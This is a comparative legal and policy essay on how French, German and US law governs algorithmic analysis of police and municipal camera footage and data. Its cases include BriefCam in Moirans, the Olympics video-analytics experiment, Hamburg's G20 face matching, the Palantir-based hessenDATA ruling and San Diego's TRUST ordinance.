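The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble reconstructed these events in *M. B... et Association La Quadrature du Net* (2025). Nobody had formally decided to use BriefCam. The contract with the camera installer covered only the software needed to steer the cameras and mask parts of the picture. The town's rules for its cameras, adopted in November 2018 shortly before the program arrived, did not mention algorithms. In October 2019, the same year BriefCam went into service, the prefect amended the authorization to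 add new purposes and reduce the number of cameras to 50. The amended text did not authorize the program either.

A resident brought the matter to light by asking for the town's documents about BriefCam in July 2020 and again in February 2021. The papers included minutes of meetings on the development of the camera system. The resident and La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, sued in August 2021. The town argued that it had made no decision that could be challenged. The judges held that the minutes, the mayor's letters to the commission on access to public documents, and a CNIL inspection in November 2023 revealed that it had.

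BriefCam had three modules. The town said it used only the first, "Review", and that facial recognition needed a licence to activate. The judges found "Review" powerful even without the other modules. Operators could filter footage by a person's sex, height, clothing, colours or movement. An "appearance similarity" filter let them follow someone from one camera to others, and they could adjust how close the match had to be. The program worked on recordings from 38 cameras. The municipal police used it mainly against fly-tipping and damage to street furniture, and to read number plates. The gendarmerie, the national force that polices smaller towns, used it under an agreement with the State.

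The town also argued that it used the program too little to be processing personal data. The court rejected this argument because the EU directive on data protection in policing defines processing broadly, as any operation on personal data, with examples such as organizing, consulting and matching. The court also quoted the directive's preamble, which calls for technology-neutral protection so that nobody can evade it by changing technique. Use of the search software was therefore subject to the directive's duties.

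The court decided the case on these duties. It reasoned that automated analysis needs specific safeguards for private life because it greatly increases the amount and precision of the information that can be drawn from footage. Moirans had set no explicit purpose and had no rules on the types of data, the area covered, the length of processing or what to tell the public. The court found breaches of Article 8 of the European Convention, the directive and the 1978 act. On 24 January 2025 it annulled the mayor's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam immediately, about five years after the program went into service.

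### Live pictures and recordings

Seven weeks before that judgment, the CNIL had taken a more permissive view of the same software. The news site Disclose reported in November 2023 that the interior ministry and some towns were using BriefCam with facial recognition. The CNIL then inspected four of the ministry's services and, separately, eight towns. Dalloz Actualité's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) reproduces its findings.

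The CNIL considered live analysis of public places unlawful in principle, except under the special law of 2023 or to produce statistics. It found no live operational use by the police or gendarmerie, but investigators had been using BriefCam and similar programs on recordings since 2015 to look for suspects, vehicles or objects. The CNIL accepted this as lawful under the criminal procedure code, provided that the investigating magistrate authorizes each use.

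The eight towns were using analysis software in three main ways, which the CNIL treated differently:

| Use by a town | The CNIL's position in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Detecting apparent offences, such as illegal parking, or "abnormal" events, such as gatherings | Unlawful in principle |
| Counting pedestrians, bicycles and lorries for statistics | Lawful if the town informs the public properly |
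| Searching footage to answer a request from judicial authorities | Lawful if necessary for the request and secure; municipal officers may not run such searches on their own initiative |

Six of the eight received formal notices to comply. The interior ministry also received one, because it had not sent the CNIL all the legally required compliance declarations and impact assessments. Its services began using these programs in 2015 but did not treat them as covered by the criminal procedure code until 2023.

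The notice also dealt with facial recognition, which BriefCam's publisher had added in a software update. The update gave some of the ministry's services a function that their own minister had described as illegal, and the CNIL learned of one investigation that had used it. Instructions not to use the function had evidently not been enough, and the CNIL ordered the ministry to remove or disable it.

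The legal basis for searching recordings is weaker than it appears in the table. The CNIL relied on Article 230-20, which covers software that makes it easier to use and cross-check information about offenders' methods ("modes opératoires"). A 2012 decree sets out the details. Ordinary street footage is not obviously information about anyone's methods. The CNIL and the ministry had to read "modes opératoires" broadly, as an open definition in a provision that grants powers, to bring BriefCam within the article. La Quadrature calls that reading far-fetched.

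The association also overstates its victory in Grenoble. La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful* argues that the court directly contradicted the CNIL, even on judicial investigations. The judges noted that the gendarmerie used the program, and they annulled the town's decision as a whole. But they annulled it because the town had set no purposes or safeguards, and they left the claimants' other arguments undecided. The wording of the Nice decision may help the association more, since it refers to systematic, automated analysis of images from public places without distinguishing live pictures from recordings. Taken literally, it also threatens the CNIL's exception for statistics. The CNIL could correctly answer that the case concerned live alerts to a municipal police force.

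### The Olympics experiment

The special law of 2023 was the French alternative to letting the old text expand. Article 10 of the law on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed algorithms to analyse images from authorized cameras and drones, live, until 31 March 2025. The aim had to be to secure a sporting, recreational or cultural event that was particularly exposed to terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree listed the eight things that the software could detect:

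- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

Nice's school program would have fitted the fourth item quite well, but it failed the other conditions because a school run is not an event at particular risk of terrorism.

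The law banned facial recognition, all biometric processing and any link with other personal data files. The software could only draw attention to one of the eight events, and no decision about an individual could rest on its alert alone. The prefect had to authorize each use, for a month at most, in a published decision that gave reasons. Operators had to keep a register of their response to each alert. The Constitutional Council upheld the article in May 2023 because of these safeguards, including the one-month limit and the exclusion of risks that threatened only property.

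Because Parliament left the list of events to a decree, ministers could in principle add a ninth without a new Act, as long as it indicated one of the risks in the law. But only Parliament could lift the ban on facial recognition.

In January 2025, an evaluation committee under Christian Vigouroux reported that the algorithmic video system had "limited and real" value. The software added little because of the heavy police presence at the Games, and the trial conditions prevented a test of its full potential. Staff were generally satisfied, and the committee found no affront to public liberties in the system's design or use. These findings only weakly support a permanent law and do not justify a ban. Supporters and opponents have both cited them. The rapporteur on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games told the law committee of the Assemblée nationale that there had been too little time in 2024,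 and gave algorithmic video as one of two examples.

### An expiry date that keeps moving

The government tried to extend the experiment before it expired. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)*, which the government added to a bill on public transport security, would have moved the end date from March 2025 to 31 December 2027. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck it out because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the Council. The experiment lapsed, but Parliament revived it on the same terms in its law on the 2030 Games, again until the end of 2027, more than two years before those Games.

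During the debates, a deputy who opposed the revival said that some towns already had algorithmic systems that broke the law, and complained that private companies write the algorithms with no real control by public authorities (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, 2025).

Within months, a public-order law known as RIPOST extended the experiment again, to 31 December 2030. The experiment now covers other kinds of event, as well as buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to the same risks, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are listed. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), the government gave an international summit and a tourist site as examples. It argued that more varied and frequent use would produce a better evaluation, and credited the idea to two senators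 who had reviewed the first experiment. The subtitle of their committee's summary, the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*, proposes extending the experiment after the Games.

The one-month limit that the Constitutional Council relied on in 2023 remains only for events, and is renewable. The final text published by the Sénat, the upper house, allows analysis for renewable periods of up to three months in places at risk because of exceptional circumstances. For places at permanent risk, it allows analysis for as long as the camera's authorization lasts, which can be five years. The Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, with several exceptions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), written after that ruling, mentions only the three-month period but still predicts near-permanent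 use. It says the minister had not yet published the list of places in September.

La Quadrature describes the sequence as a strategy of small steps that prevents a real debate. The dates support the claim about small steps, but the claim about debate is harder to accept, since Parliament has debated the matter at least three times in three years and each text has been public. The association's criticism of the risk test is stronger, because officials have found that Taylor Swift concerts, a pop awards ceremony and football matches meet it. A separate bill to extend algorithmic video to general use, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), went to the Senate's law committee on 12 May 2026 and has not become law.

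### Algorithms in shops

The Internal Security Code also applies to shops when they film areas open to the public. Some already use software that analyzes customers' movements for signs of theft and alerts staff. La Quadrature says that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have both found such software illegal, but that shops continue to install it on a large scale.

Midy's bill would give automatic analysis of shops' camera images a legal basis. His first version was permanent and covered live or recorded images in shops at particular risk of assault or theft. In committee he rewrote it on the model of the Olympics law. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse* (2026), which deputies passed on 16 February 2026, allows only live detection to prevent theft, and only until 31 December 2027. It requires an impact assessment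 and a prefect's authorization, and bans biometric data and facial recognition. Suppliers may not train their software on the shops' footage.

The bill has since stalled. Midy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law, but the joint committee of deputies and senators dropped the amendment from the final text. The bill also has a constitutional weakness. In 2023 the Constitutional Council weighed in the Olympics law's favour that its experiment excluded risks to property, whereas this bill targets shop theft, which is almost entirely a risk to property.

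### The case for the towns and suppliers

Supporters of analysis software argue that a camera is of little use if nobody watches its footage. Midy makes this point about shops, where cameras are already lawful and theft is cutting into turnover, but it applies equally to a town with 50 cameras and a small police force. BriefCam claims in its manual that its software identifies threats much faster. The CNIL, which is independent of the company, agrees that such programs speed up searches through many hours of footage.

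Nice had the most sympathetic case for adding algorithms to authorized cameras. Its program detected cars where children cross the road and left the police to decide what to do. Under the ruling, it needs an Act of Parliament, whereas police in London can scan the faces of passers-by without one. Treating every kind of automatic analysis alike burdens the least intrusive tools most, because their promoters are least likely to get parliamentary time. The French rationale is presumably that such tools rarely stay unintrusive. A program that finds a parked car in front of a school needs little change to find a particular car, and BriefCam acquired facial recognition in an update.

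The rule may not have blocked much in practice. All eight towns that the CNIL inspected were using analysis software, and Moirans stopped only because a resident requested its documents and then spent more than three years in court. The RIPOST law may also let Nice resume some detection. If the minister listed a school as particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, the city could ask the prefect for permission to detect vehicles in a forbidden zone outside it. Algorithmic enforcement of routine parking rules would still need another Act.

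## Germany: from "other technical means" to automated police data analysis

In the Nice case, French judges held that permission to film does not include permission to analyse the pictures, because no provision mentioned analysis. In 1992, German legislators tried to avoid that difficulty by letting investigators use "other" technical equipment without defining it, and left the courts to decide what the word covered.

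### A GPS receiver in a suspect's car

An Act against drug trafficking and organized crime put the clause into section 100c of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Investigators could secretly photograph and film a suspect, and could also use "other special technical means intended for observation purposes" to establish the facts or find out where the suspect was. They could use these other means only if the offence was of considerable significance and other methods were harder or less promising. Separate paragraphs covered listening devices.

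Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered the clause in *2 BvR 581/01* (2005). The complainant, a member of the militant Anti-Imperialist Cell, carried out four bomb attacks in 1995. Police and intelligence officers filmed the entrance to his mother's house, tapped telephones and opened his post. He and his co-defendant regularly shook off the officers following their cars, and they used scanners to find two hidden radio beacons and then disabled them. In December 1995, on the order of the Federal Prosecutor General, investigators installed a GPS receiver in the co-defendant's car. Every minute it stored the date, time, speed and a position accurate to 50 metres. Investigators downloaded the data every few days until the complainant's arrest in February 1996, and the trial court relied on it when sentencing him to 13 years.

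The defendant argued that "technical means" could cover inventions nobody could foresee. The trial court had treated GPS as a radio beacon with greater range and precision. On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice found that legislators had chosen the phrase to allow for technical progress, including systems that police could not yet have used in 1992.

The Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in April 2005 but thought the comparison with a beacon was inadequate, because officers must already know roughly where a suspect is to pick up a beacon's signal, and GPS has no such limit. The judges relied instead on the clause's place in the code. Legislators must describe technical instruments precisely enough for people to recognize what the law allows, but they need not choose words that exclude every innovation. The neighboring paragraphs covered simple photography and filming on one side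 and sound recording on the other, so the judges read the clause between them as covering technical observation used for locating people, including by GPS.

The clause therefore left the choice of device open but largely fixed its function. Police could replace a beacon with a satellite receiver, but they would have needed a different power to use a receiver that also recorded conversation. The clause also applied only to crimes of at least medium seriousness that were likely to disturb the public's sense of security considerably. English police scan faces under a common law power whose wording limits neither the function nor the seriousness of the offence, so judges there had to look for limits in force policies.

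Part of the reasoning depended on the state of the technology. An expert had told the judges that GPS reception was restricted indoors and between tall buildings, so they concluded that legislators did not have to expect GPS to become an especially intrusive form of observation that the constitution would allow only under stricter conditions. A smartphone that also uses wireless networks and mobile masts to fix its position has fewer gaps in coverage, so a court could not simply repeat the finding for today's trackers.

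### The duty to watch technical change

The Court accepted open terms on the condition that legislators follow technical developments closely, because information technology changes quickly and puts fundamental rights at risk. If the way police and courts apply an open term goes wrong, legislators must, if necessary, correct it with further legislation.

Since November 2000, another section of the code had required a judge's approval for observing a suspect for more than a month, whatever equipment police used. The complainant argued that a judge should have reviewed the surveillance of him as a whole. The Court replied that legislators had been entitled to wait and see how practice developed, and it treated the later rule as an example of the checking that the constitution demands. This reasoning was fair to the legislators, but it did not help people whom police had tracked before the rule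 took effect.

The duty is weaker than a re-approval trigger, because the Court set no review date and named no event that would oblige the Bundestag, the federal parliament, to act. In practice, somebody has to bring a complaint and persuade judges that legislators have waited too long. Proponents of scheduled legislative review base their arguments on this weakness.

The complainant also objected to investigators using many methods at once. The Court agreed that separate measures can add up to a heavier interference, and that round-the-clock surveillance producing a full personality profile is always unconstitutional. But it thought procedure could prevent this without a special statute. The prosecutor must know of every measure against a person, officers must document all of them in the file, and different prosecutors must not investigate the same person without knowing of one another.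 These safeguards deal with several teams watching one suspect, but are of little use when software joins records about thousands of people. The Court held a hearing on that problem in December 2022.

### Uzun v Germany

The complainant then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Case of Uzun v. Germany* (2010) that Germany had not violated Article 8. The court accepted that GPS tracking had interfered with his private life, since investigators had systematically collected and stored data on his movements for some three months. But it considered tracking less intrusive than filming or listening, which it said usually "disclose more information on a person's conduct, opinions or feelings".

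Because of this ranking, the judges applied the more general test of whether German law protected people adequately against arbitrary use, instead of the strict list of statutory safeguards they require for telephone tapping. They accepted that courts may clarify a rule case by case, provided the result is consistent with the essence of the rule and reasonably foreseeable. A clause on special technical means for observing suspects met that requirement when applied to GPS. The judges also gave weight to the restriction to serious offences and to the criminal courts' power to exclude unlawfully obtained evidence.

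Foreseeability was easier to establish in *Uzun* than in *Bridges*, because the German clause was aimed at suspects and allowed measures against others only under stricter conditions, whereas South Wales Police could put almost anyone on a watchlist. *Uzun* is weaker where it ranks surveillance by type of sensor. Three months of positions, once software has matched them to addresses, can reveal visits to a place of worship, a clinic or a party office, and so a good deal about a person's opinions.

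### Face matching after the G20 summit

Hamburg's police then used software on footage they already had, under a much less specific clause. After serious rioting during the city's G20 summit in July 2017, a special police commission named "Black Block" collected about 32,000 image and video files from police cameras, commuter train stations, the internet and members of the public, who uploaded recordings to a federal police website. The police bought the face-recognition software Videmo 360 and, from November 2017, used it to compute a template for every face it found in the files. When prosecutors ordered a search for a suspect, the software compared the suspect's face with the templates and showed officers the matching files.

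According to *Face recognition after G20* (2019), a report on the journalistic site digit.site36.net, the police had run 782 searches by September 2019. They did not link the templates to any other database, but the collection included everyone the software had detected, most of whom were not suspects. A person could be included just for taking a commuter train between 6 and 10 July 2017.

No provision of the Code of Criminal Procedure dealt with this biometric processing. The police argued that the code let them gather the footage and that the templates merely helped them search it. For the processing itself, they relied on section 48 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which allows authorities to process sensitive data, including biometric data, where this is strictly necessary for their task. The section does not list offences or specify equipment or methods.

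Johannes Caspar, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, considered the section far too general. On 18 December 2018, his office, the HmbBfDI (2018), ordered the police to delete the template database but not the footage. The office explained in *Mündliche Verhandlung zum Einsatz von Gesichtserkennungssoftware*, a statement for the court hearing, that officers could still look through the pictures themselves.

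Caspar's argument resembled the French data protection authority's view of "augmented" cameras. He said that templates made faces machine-readable and let police reconstruct people's movements, contacts and attendance at demonstrations on a scale that watching video could not match. He wanted legislators to name the technique and to specify the offences, the material, the period covered and procedural safeguards such as a judge's order. The 2005 GPS ruling partly supports him, because the Court required legislators to describe technical instruments precisely. The observation clause in that case at least had a defined function, while section 48 covers any use of any biometric data that meets its necessity test.

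### The administrative court sides with the police

In October 2019 Hamburg's administrative court annulled the order (Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg, *17 K 203/19*, 2019). The judges held that a commissioner may object only to processing that actually takes place. Caspar had concentrated on the creation of the database and what police might do with it, and had left out the searches, whose results showed only people resembling a suspect. The judges thought the existing rules on purpose and necessity would already forbid police from using the templates to profile demonstrators.

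The court also held that section 48 was a sufficient legal basis. It cited the section's place in a chapter headed "Legal bases for the processing of personal data" and concluded that it regulated sensitive data in criminal investigations comprehensively, unless a more specific rule existed. Section 48 implements a European directive that permits biometric processing for policing only where it is strictly necessary and, ordinarily, authorized by law. The court thus read the clause that restricts such processing as also authorizing it. In the Nice case, by contrast, the Conseil d'État refused to treat an exemption from the AI Act's high-risk rules as permission.

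The test of strict necessity did little to limit the police either. They said that officers would need years to view the material themselves, and Caspar did not dispute this. But the judges measured necessity against the purpose the police had set, which was to search this collection in the way they had described, and the software was bound to be necessary for that.

Caspar's complaint that the section was too vague failed for a different reason. The judges said this was a constitutional objection to an Act of Parliament, and doubted that a commissioner could ever disapply an Act by administrative order. He could have demanded smaller things, such as a written founding order for the database, automatic logging of access and proof of eventual deletion. Some of these were plainly missing. The police had never drawn up the founding order that the code provides for, and the prosecutor's instruction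 to search only for suspects in medium and serious crime had been oral. The Verwaltungsgericht Hamburg had a point, since these safeguards would have helped people at once, but they would still have left the police and prosecutors to decide whether to scan the crowd's faces.

### How the dispute ended

The police deleted the templates while Caspar was seeking permission to appeal, saying that their investigations were over and the data was no longer necessary. They announced this in May 2020, according to *Polizei Hamburg* (2020), a report on the news site datensicherheit.de. Hamburg's higher administrative court still admitted the appeal in December 2022 because it saw unresolved questions about how far a commissioner may examine the legal basis for another authority's processing, according to the HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2022* (2023).

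The higher court never answered them, so thousands of people did not learn whether the police had been entitled to process their faces. Both sides declared the dispute over because the database no longer existed, and the court closed the case on 17 May 2023. The 2019 judgment lost its effect, and the interior authority, which supervises the police, had to pay the costs. The HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024) explains that the costs order was made on procedural grounds and was not a verdict for the commissioner. The authority had wanted a declaration that the deletion order was unlawful from the start, and the court considered that request inadmissible because it saw no risk of a repetition.

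### Hesse and Hamburg: combining what the police already hold

By then the Constitutional Court had ruled on a related question. Hesse's police had been using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir. It searches across previously separate police databases and shows links between people, addresses, vehicles and events. Hesse gave it a legal basis in 2018 in section 25a of its police act, and Hamburg passed a similar section in 2019 but had not used it. Both sections let police analyse stored personal data with an "automated application" in justified individual cases, to prevent listed serious crimes or avert certain dangers. Police could "in particular" find relationships between people, groups, objects and places, and evaluate data statistically.

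The wording was technology-neutral, and the words "in particular" meant that the list of functions was not exhaustive. The two states could argue that the police already held every record lawfully and that officers had always compared files.

In its judgment of 16 February 2023, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) accepted that using old findings as leads is ordinary police work, but held that automated analysis further interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses. German constitutional law gives people a right to informational self-determination, a say over who may use their personal data and for what, so using data beyond its original purpose needs its own justification. The analysis itself also interferes with this right, because it can produce knowledge that none of the files contained. For example, one file might contain a witness's address, another a number from a seized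 phone, and a third the registration of a car in an accident. Each is fairly harmless alone, but software that joins them may produce a profile of somebody whom no officer had reason to investigate.

The ruling did not prohibit such platforms. The judges made the conditions depend on how much the law allows, and named two things that legislators can control:

- **The data.** The interference grows with the amount and variety of data, and with the intrusiveness of the original collection. Records from a bugged home weigh more than a register of vehicles. It also grows when the data covers many uninvolved people, as case-handling files do, because they include victims, witnesses and people who reported something.
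- **The method.** A search that starts from a specific lead weighs less than an open search for statistical anomalies. An analysis weighs more again if it produces assessments of people, such as a judgement of how dangerous somebody is.

If the permitted data and methods allow a serious interference, police may use the analysis only to protect especially weighty interests, such as life or the security of the state, and only when facts indicate a sufficiently specific danger. Legislators may set a lower threshold if they limit the data and methods so clearly and tightly that the interference becomes considerably less serious. Legislators must decide the essentials themselves, but officials may settle technical details in general rules that they document and publish.

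Legislators can therefore choose an open definition if they set a strict threshold for its use. The sections in Hesse and Hamburg combined the widest range of data and methods with a low threshold, since they required no specific danger when the aim was to prevent listed crimes. The Court held that part of both sections unconstitutional. It had upheld the openly worded 2005 clause because "observation" described a bounded activity. "Analysis" has no comparable boundary, and a software update can change its meaning.

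### Self-learning systems

The judges discussed artificial intelligence although the case did not depend on any AI product. Officers ordinarily apply patterns that have a basis in criminology. A self-learning system can develop those patterns further, or generate new ones, and then draw conclusions about individuals from them. As the system moves away from its original programming, officers and courts may find it harder to trace how it reached a result, which makes errors difficult to challenge, and the state could lose control over the tool. The Court also warned of the risk of discriminatory algorithms and, where the software comes from private companies or foreign states, of unnoticed manipulation or access to data.

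Neither section excluded such systems, and that counted against both. The Court assesses a power by what its text permits, so it made no difference what hessenDATA could do at the time. The Hamburg administrative court had held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on possible uses. It acknowledged that constitutional judges consider them, but distinguished that task from an official's order in a single case. Both positions can be correct, but together they leave a gap. When police add a function under an open clause, the regulator must wait until they misuse it, and only a constitutional complaint can challenge the breadth of the clause.

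Hamburg's provision became void at once. The Court let Hesse's stay in force until the end of September 2023 at the latest, because police there were already using the platform thousands of times a year. Until then, much stricter conditions written by the Court applied.

### The laws that followed

Hesse replaced its section in summer 2023 and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria, which had bought its own Palantir platform, gave it a legal basis in its police act in August 2024. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract with Palantir in spring 2025, before the state parliament passed the necessary power that November. Buying the software first puts some pressure on a parliament to write a power that fits the product.

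The federal government has had more difficulty. In October 2024 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, refused its consent to a bill that would have let the federal police authorities use automated data analysis and search the internet for matching faces. The interior ministry prepared new drafts in 2025.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights group that supported the 2023 complaints, has also challenged the analysis powers of North Rhine-Westphalia, the new version in Hesse and, in July 2025, the Bavarian law before the Constitutional Court. These cases raise a harder question than in 2023, because legislators have now written limits and the dispute is over whether they are tight enough. The group argues that the new rules still expose too many uninvolved people to analysis. The states answer that police cannot find links in time if officers have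 to search each database by hand. That argument has some force in a terrorism case, but less when police use the same platform for everyday crime.

The Court had left Hamburg with no provision on preventive analysis, and legislators have since revised the police data act (HmbBfDI, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024*, 2025). In a project called IVBeo2, the city's police are also training AI to develop their video surveillance further (HmbBfDI, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*).

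## United States cities: streetlights, number-plate readers and local surveillance ordinances

American police generally do not need a statute to film a public street, so they rarely have to show, as German police did, that an old power covers a new technique. To protect residents, some city councils have passed ordinances that require a public vote on surveillance technology. San Diego, California, passed one after police began using streetlight cameras that the city had installed to save energy and study traffic.

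### San Diego's smart streetlights

In December 2016 the city's Environmental Services Department asked the council to approve streetlights that staff could dim from afar and that would collect data on traffic and pedestrians. General Electric offered a $30 million loan for the work, which the city would repay over 13 years out of lower energy bills. The local broadcaster KPBS reported an expected saving of $2.2 million a year. According to La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program*, the project covered 14,000 lights, and 3,200 units had cameras and microphones, which city staff called "sensor nodes". (La Prensa puts the council's vote in July, not December.)

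One page of the council's papers listed surveillance as a possible data service, along with gunshot detection, parking and pedestrian planning. The news site Voice of San Diego found that nobody asked about that page. Council members focused on the interest rate and maintenance, and the hearings lasted a few minutes. Chris Cate, who voted for the project, remembered staff saying that police could not access the raw video because another company held it. The contract suggested otherwise, since it gave city agencies access to the underlying data and gave the vendor ownership of all "processed data", according to Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance*.

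San Diego police leaders began to realize in 2017 that they could get video from the city's streetlamp cameras. In August 2018, officers investigating a downtown killing had already arrested a suspect when they noticed a camera in a streetlamp at the intersection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego police ramp up use of streetlamp cameras to crack cases* (2019). City Hall gave them the footage. Police had used the cameras in dozens of investigations by early 2019, and eventually in more than 200.

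Cate and another council member, Scott Sherman, learned of this in 2019, when Voice of San Diego contacted them. The city held its public meeting about the cameras more than two years after the council's vote. Police posted their own rules that March, and the sustainability department, which by then ran the project, let the police chief decide who could view the video. Officers did have to request footage through an outside company that logged access, the system deleted video after five days, and the microphones were off. But the two departments had settled the new use without the council that paid for the lights.

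### The TRUST ordinance

In January 2020 San Diego's sustainability department proposed a policy that covered only streetlight data. A council committee unanimously rejected it and, according to the recitals to the City of San Diego's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 5 of the San Diego Municipal Code*, asked for a wider framework. Mayor Kevin Faulconer had the cameras and sensors switched off later that year. In November the council unanimously backed a general ordinance, according to Wray (2020), *San Diego City Council backs surveillance technology ordinances*. It did not adopt the final version, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance, until August 2022.

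The San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) contains the amended text, which defines surveillance technology as any software, electronic device or system "used, designed, or primarily intended" to observe, collect, analyze or share information that can be associated with an individual or group. Its examples, which do not limit the definition, include plate readers, gunshot detectors and gait analysis software. The word "used" covers cases like the streetlights, because a device designed to count cars becomes surveillance technology once somebody uses it to look for a person.

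Before acquiring such a technology, city staff must hold a public meeting in every council district where they will use it. They must also write an impact report and a use policy, and submit both to a volunteer Privacy Advisory Board. The council may then approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. An approved policy is legally enforceable, and a person harmed by a material violation can sue for at least $1,000, although the city first has 30 days to fix the violation.

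In San Diego, city departments first decide whether a tool meets the definition, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). In Seattle, a central privacy office decides. Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) lists 104 technologies and projects, of which one needed a new impact report and 13 fell under existing reports or exemptions. At that rate, the officials who classify technologies decide far more cases than the council does.

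San Diego classes a technology as "existing", and temporarily grandfathers it, if the city possessed, used or had a contract for it before 9 September 2022. This applies regardless of the technology's functions, so a camera bought in 2021 remains an existing camera whatever software it later runs. A separate clause requires the council to approve the use of new or existing technology "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location" that the approved policy does not already cover, even if nobody has bought or altered anything. The clause would probably have applied to what happened in 2018, since solving a murder is a different purpose from counting cars.

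### Three hundred technologies

The definition was so broad that the city struggled to review everything it covered. It applied to about 300 technologies already in use, from drones to internet search engines, and the police used more than 70 of them, according to the Times of San Diego. The council had allowed one year to review them all. The city's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst had predicted that staff time would be an obvious cost. When the council took up the deadline in July 2023, the advisory board's chair said the board had not fully reviewed any of them. KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023) reports that the council then extended the deadline by up to three years. StateScoop calculated that the city would need to review seven or eight technologies a month to finish by September 2026.

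The council voted quickly on the streetlights, this time knowing that it was approving a police system. In August 2023 it authorized police to use cameras and plate readers on 500 of them, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) describes. Many of the activists who had protested against the first network also opposed the new one.

In February 2024 the council amended the ordinance again, at the mayor's request. After the September 2026 deadline, staff must submit to the board at least one item a month of existing technology that still has no approved policy. At that minimum pace, submitting 300 items would take 25 years, and the police department's 70 would take almost six. Staff may go faster, and exemptions have shortened the list. The city can apparently keep using each item until staff submit it. Staff have to stop using a technology only if the council considers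 it and has not approved it within four meetings.

The amended ordinance has 17 exemptions. Many are sensible, such as those for printers, medical equipment and parking sensors. The last one covers software that police use "to analyze approved or exempted surveillance technology and its associated data". KPBS (2024) reports that council member Raul Campillo added it during the debate. Another member, Sean Elo-Rivera, objected that "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved is super concerning".

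Elo-Rivera was right to worry, because the exemption is itself an open definition that covers any analysis software police may use in future, including kinds that did not exist in 2024. For cameras with an approved policy, the council can still use the clause about new purposes and manners of use. If the policy describes officers reviewing footage after a crime, a tool that follows one person from camera to camera is arguably a new manner of using the footage. Police could reply that the tool only speeds up the same review.

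The ordinance exempts fixed security cameras that protect city buildings and utilities, so they need no policy. It also exempts the software that police use to analyse their footage. As written, police could add face search to those cameras without a report or a vote, even though the ordinance lists facial recognition as an example of surveillance technology.

Supporters of the amendments had a fair complaint about the workload, and few people attended some of the public meetings. The digital rights group EFF called the change a stunning reversal that cut much of the ordinance's transparency. Courthouse News lists other exemptions that had little to do with printers, including a regional police database that US border officers can also use, and city staff assigned to federal task forces. The council could have exempted office equipment, which would have relieved most of the burden, and kept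 analysis software under review.

Berkeley, also in California, has taken that course. In June 2026 its police asked the council to approve software that searches records they already hold or may lawfully consult, including plate-reader data, drone data and fixed-camera footage. Buddenhagen and Louis (2026), in *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Submissions for Community Video Streams and Investigative Software*, acknowledge that the software captures nothing from the public. The software, which costs about $75,000 a year, still got its own report and policy. The policy bans face recognition, and police promise to treat any AI output only as a lead that needs independent corroboration. But one clause lets the software connect to any surveillance technology the council approves later, so each future approval may also expand what the software can search. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations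 to Council* (2026), from the city's police oversight board, includes a letter about this kind of accumulation under the heading "Cumulative Surveillance Architecture".

### What happens when a vendor sends an update

A software update can also add a function without a purchase for a council to examine. Under San Diego's ordinance, once the council has approved a use policy, staff may sign further contracts without more public review unless a contract "seeks to expand the capabilities" of the technology. An update under an existing contract may not count as a new one, but the annual report must list any software update, hardware upgrade or configuration change that expanded or reduced what a technology can do.

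The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to include changes the vendor made unprompted in the report due each February, and to ask the vendor if they do not know of any. It also says that departments can no longer leave maintenance to a vendor without watching for changes. The advice is good, but the report can reach the council many months after officers start using a new function.

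New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish an impact and use policy for a surveillance technology before using it and to invite comments, but the council does not vote. The department must publish an addendum when it acquires "enhancements" to a technology, or uses it for a purpose or in a manner not previously disclosed. On paper, this requirement applies more broadly than San Diego's contract clause because it covers even free enhancements.

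In 2022 the city's inspector general for the police found that the department had put many tools under one group policy. Grouping weakens the trigger, because a policy for a whole class of tools can be so general that a new product in that class seems to add nothing. Grouping is sometimes practical, since two similar cameras from different makers hardly need separate documents. But products in one group may have quite different software, and the public cannot object to capabilities that no policy describes.

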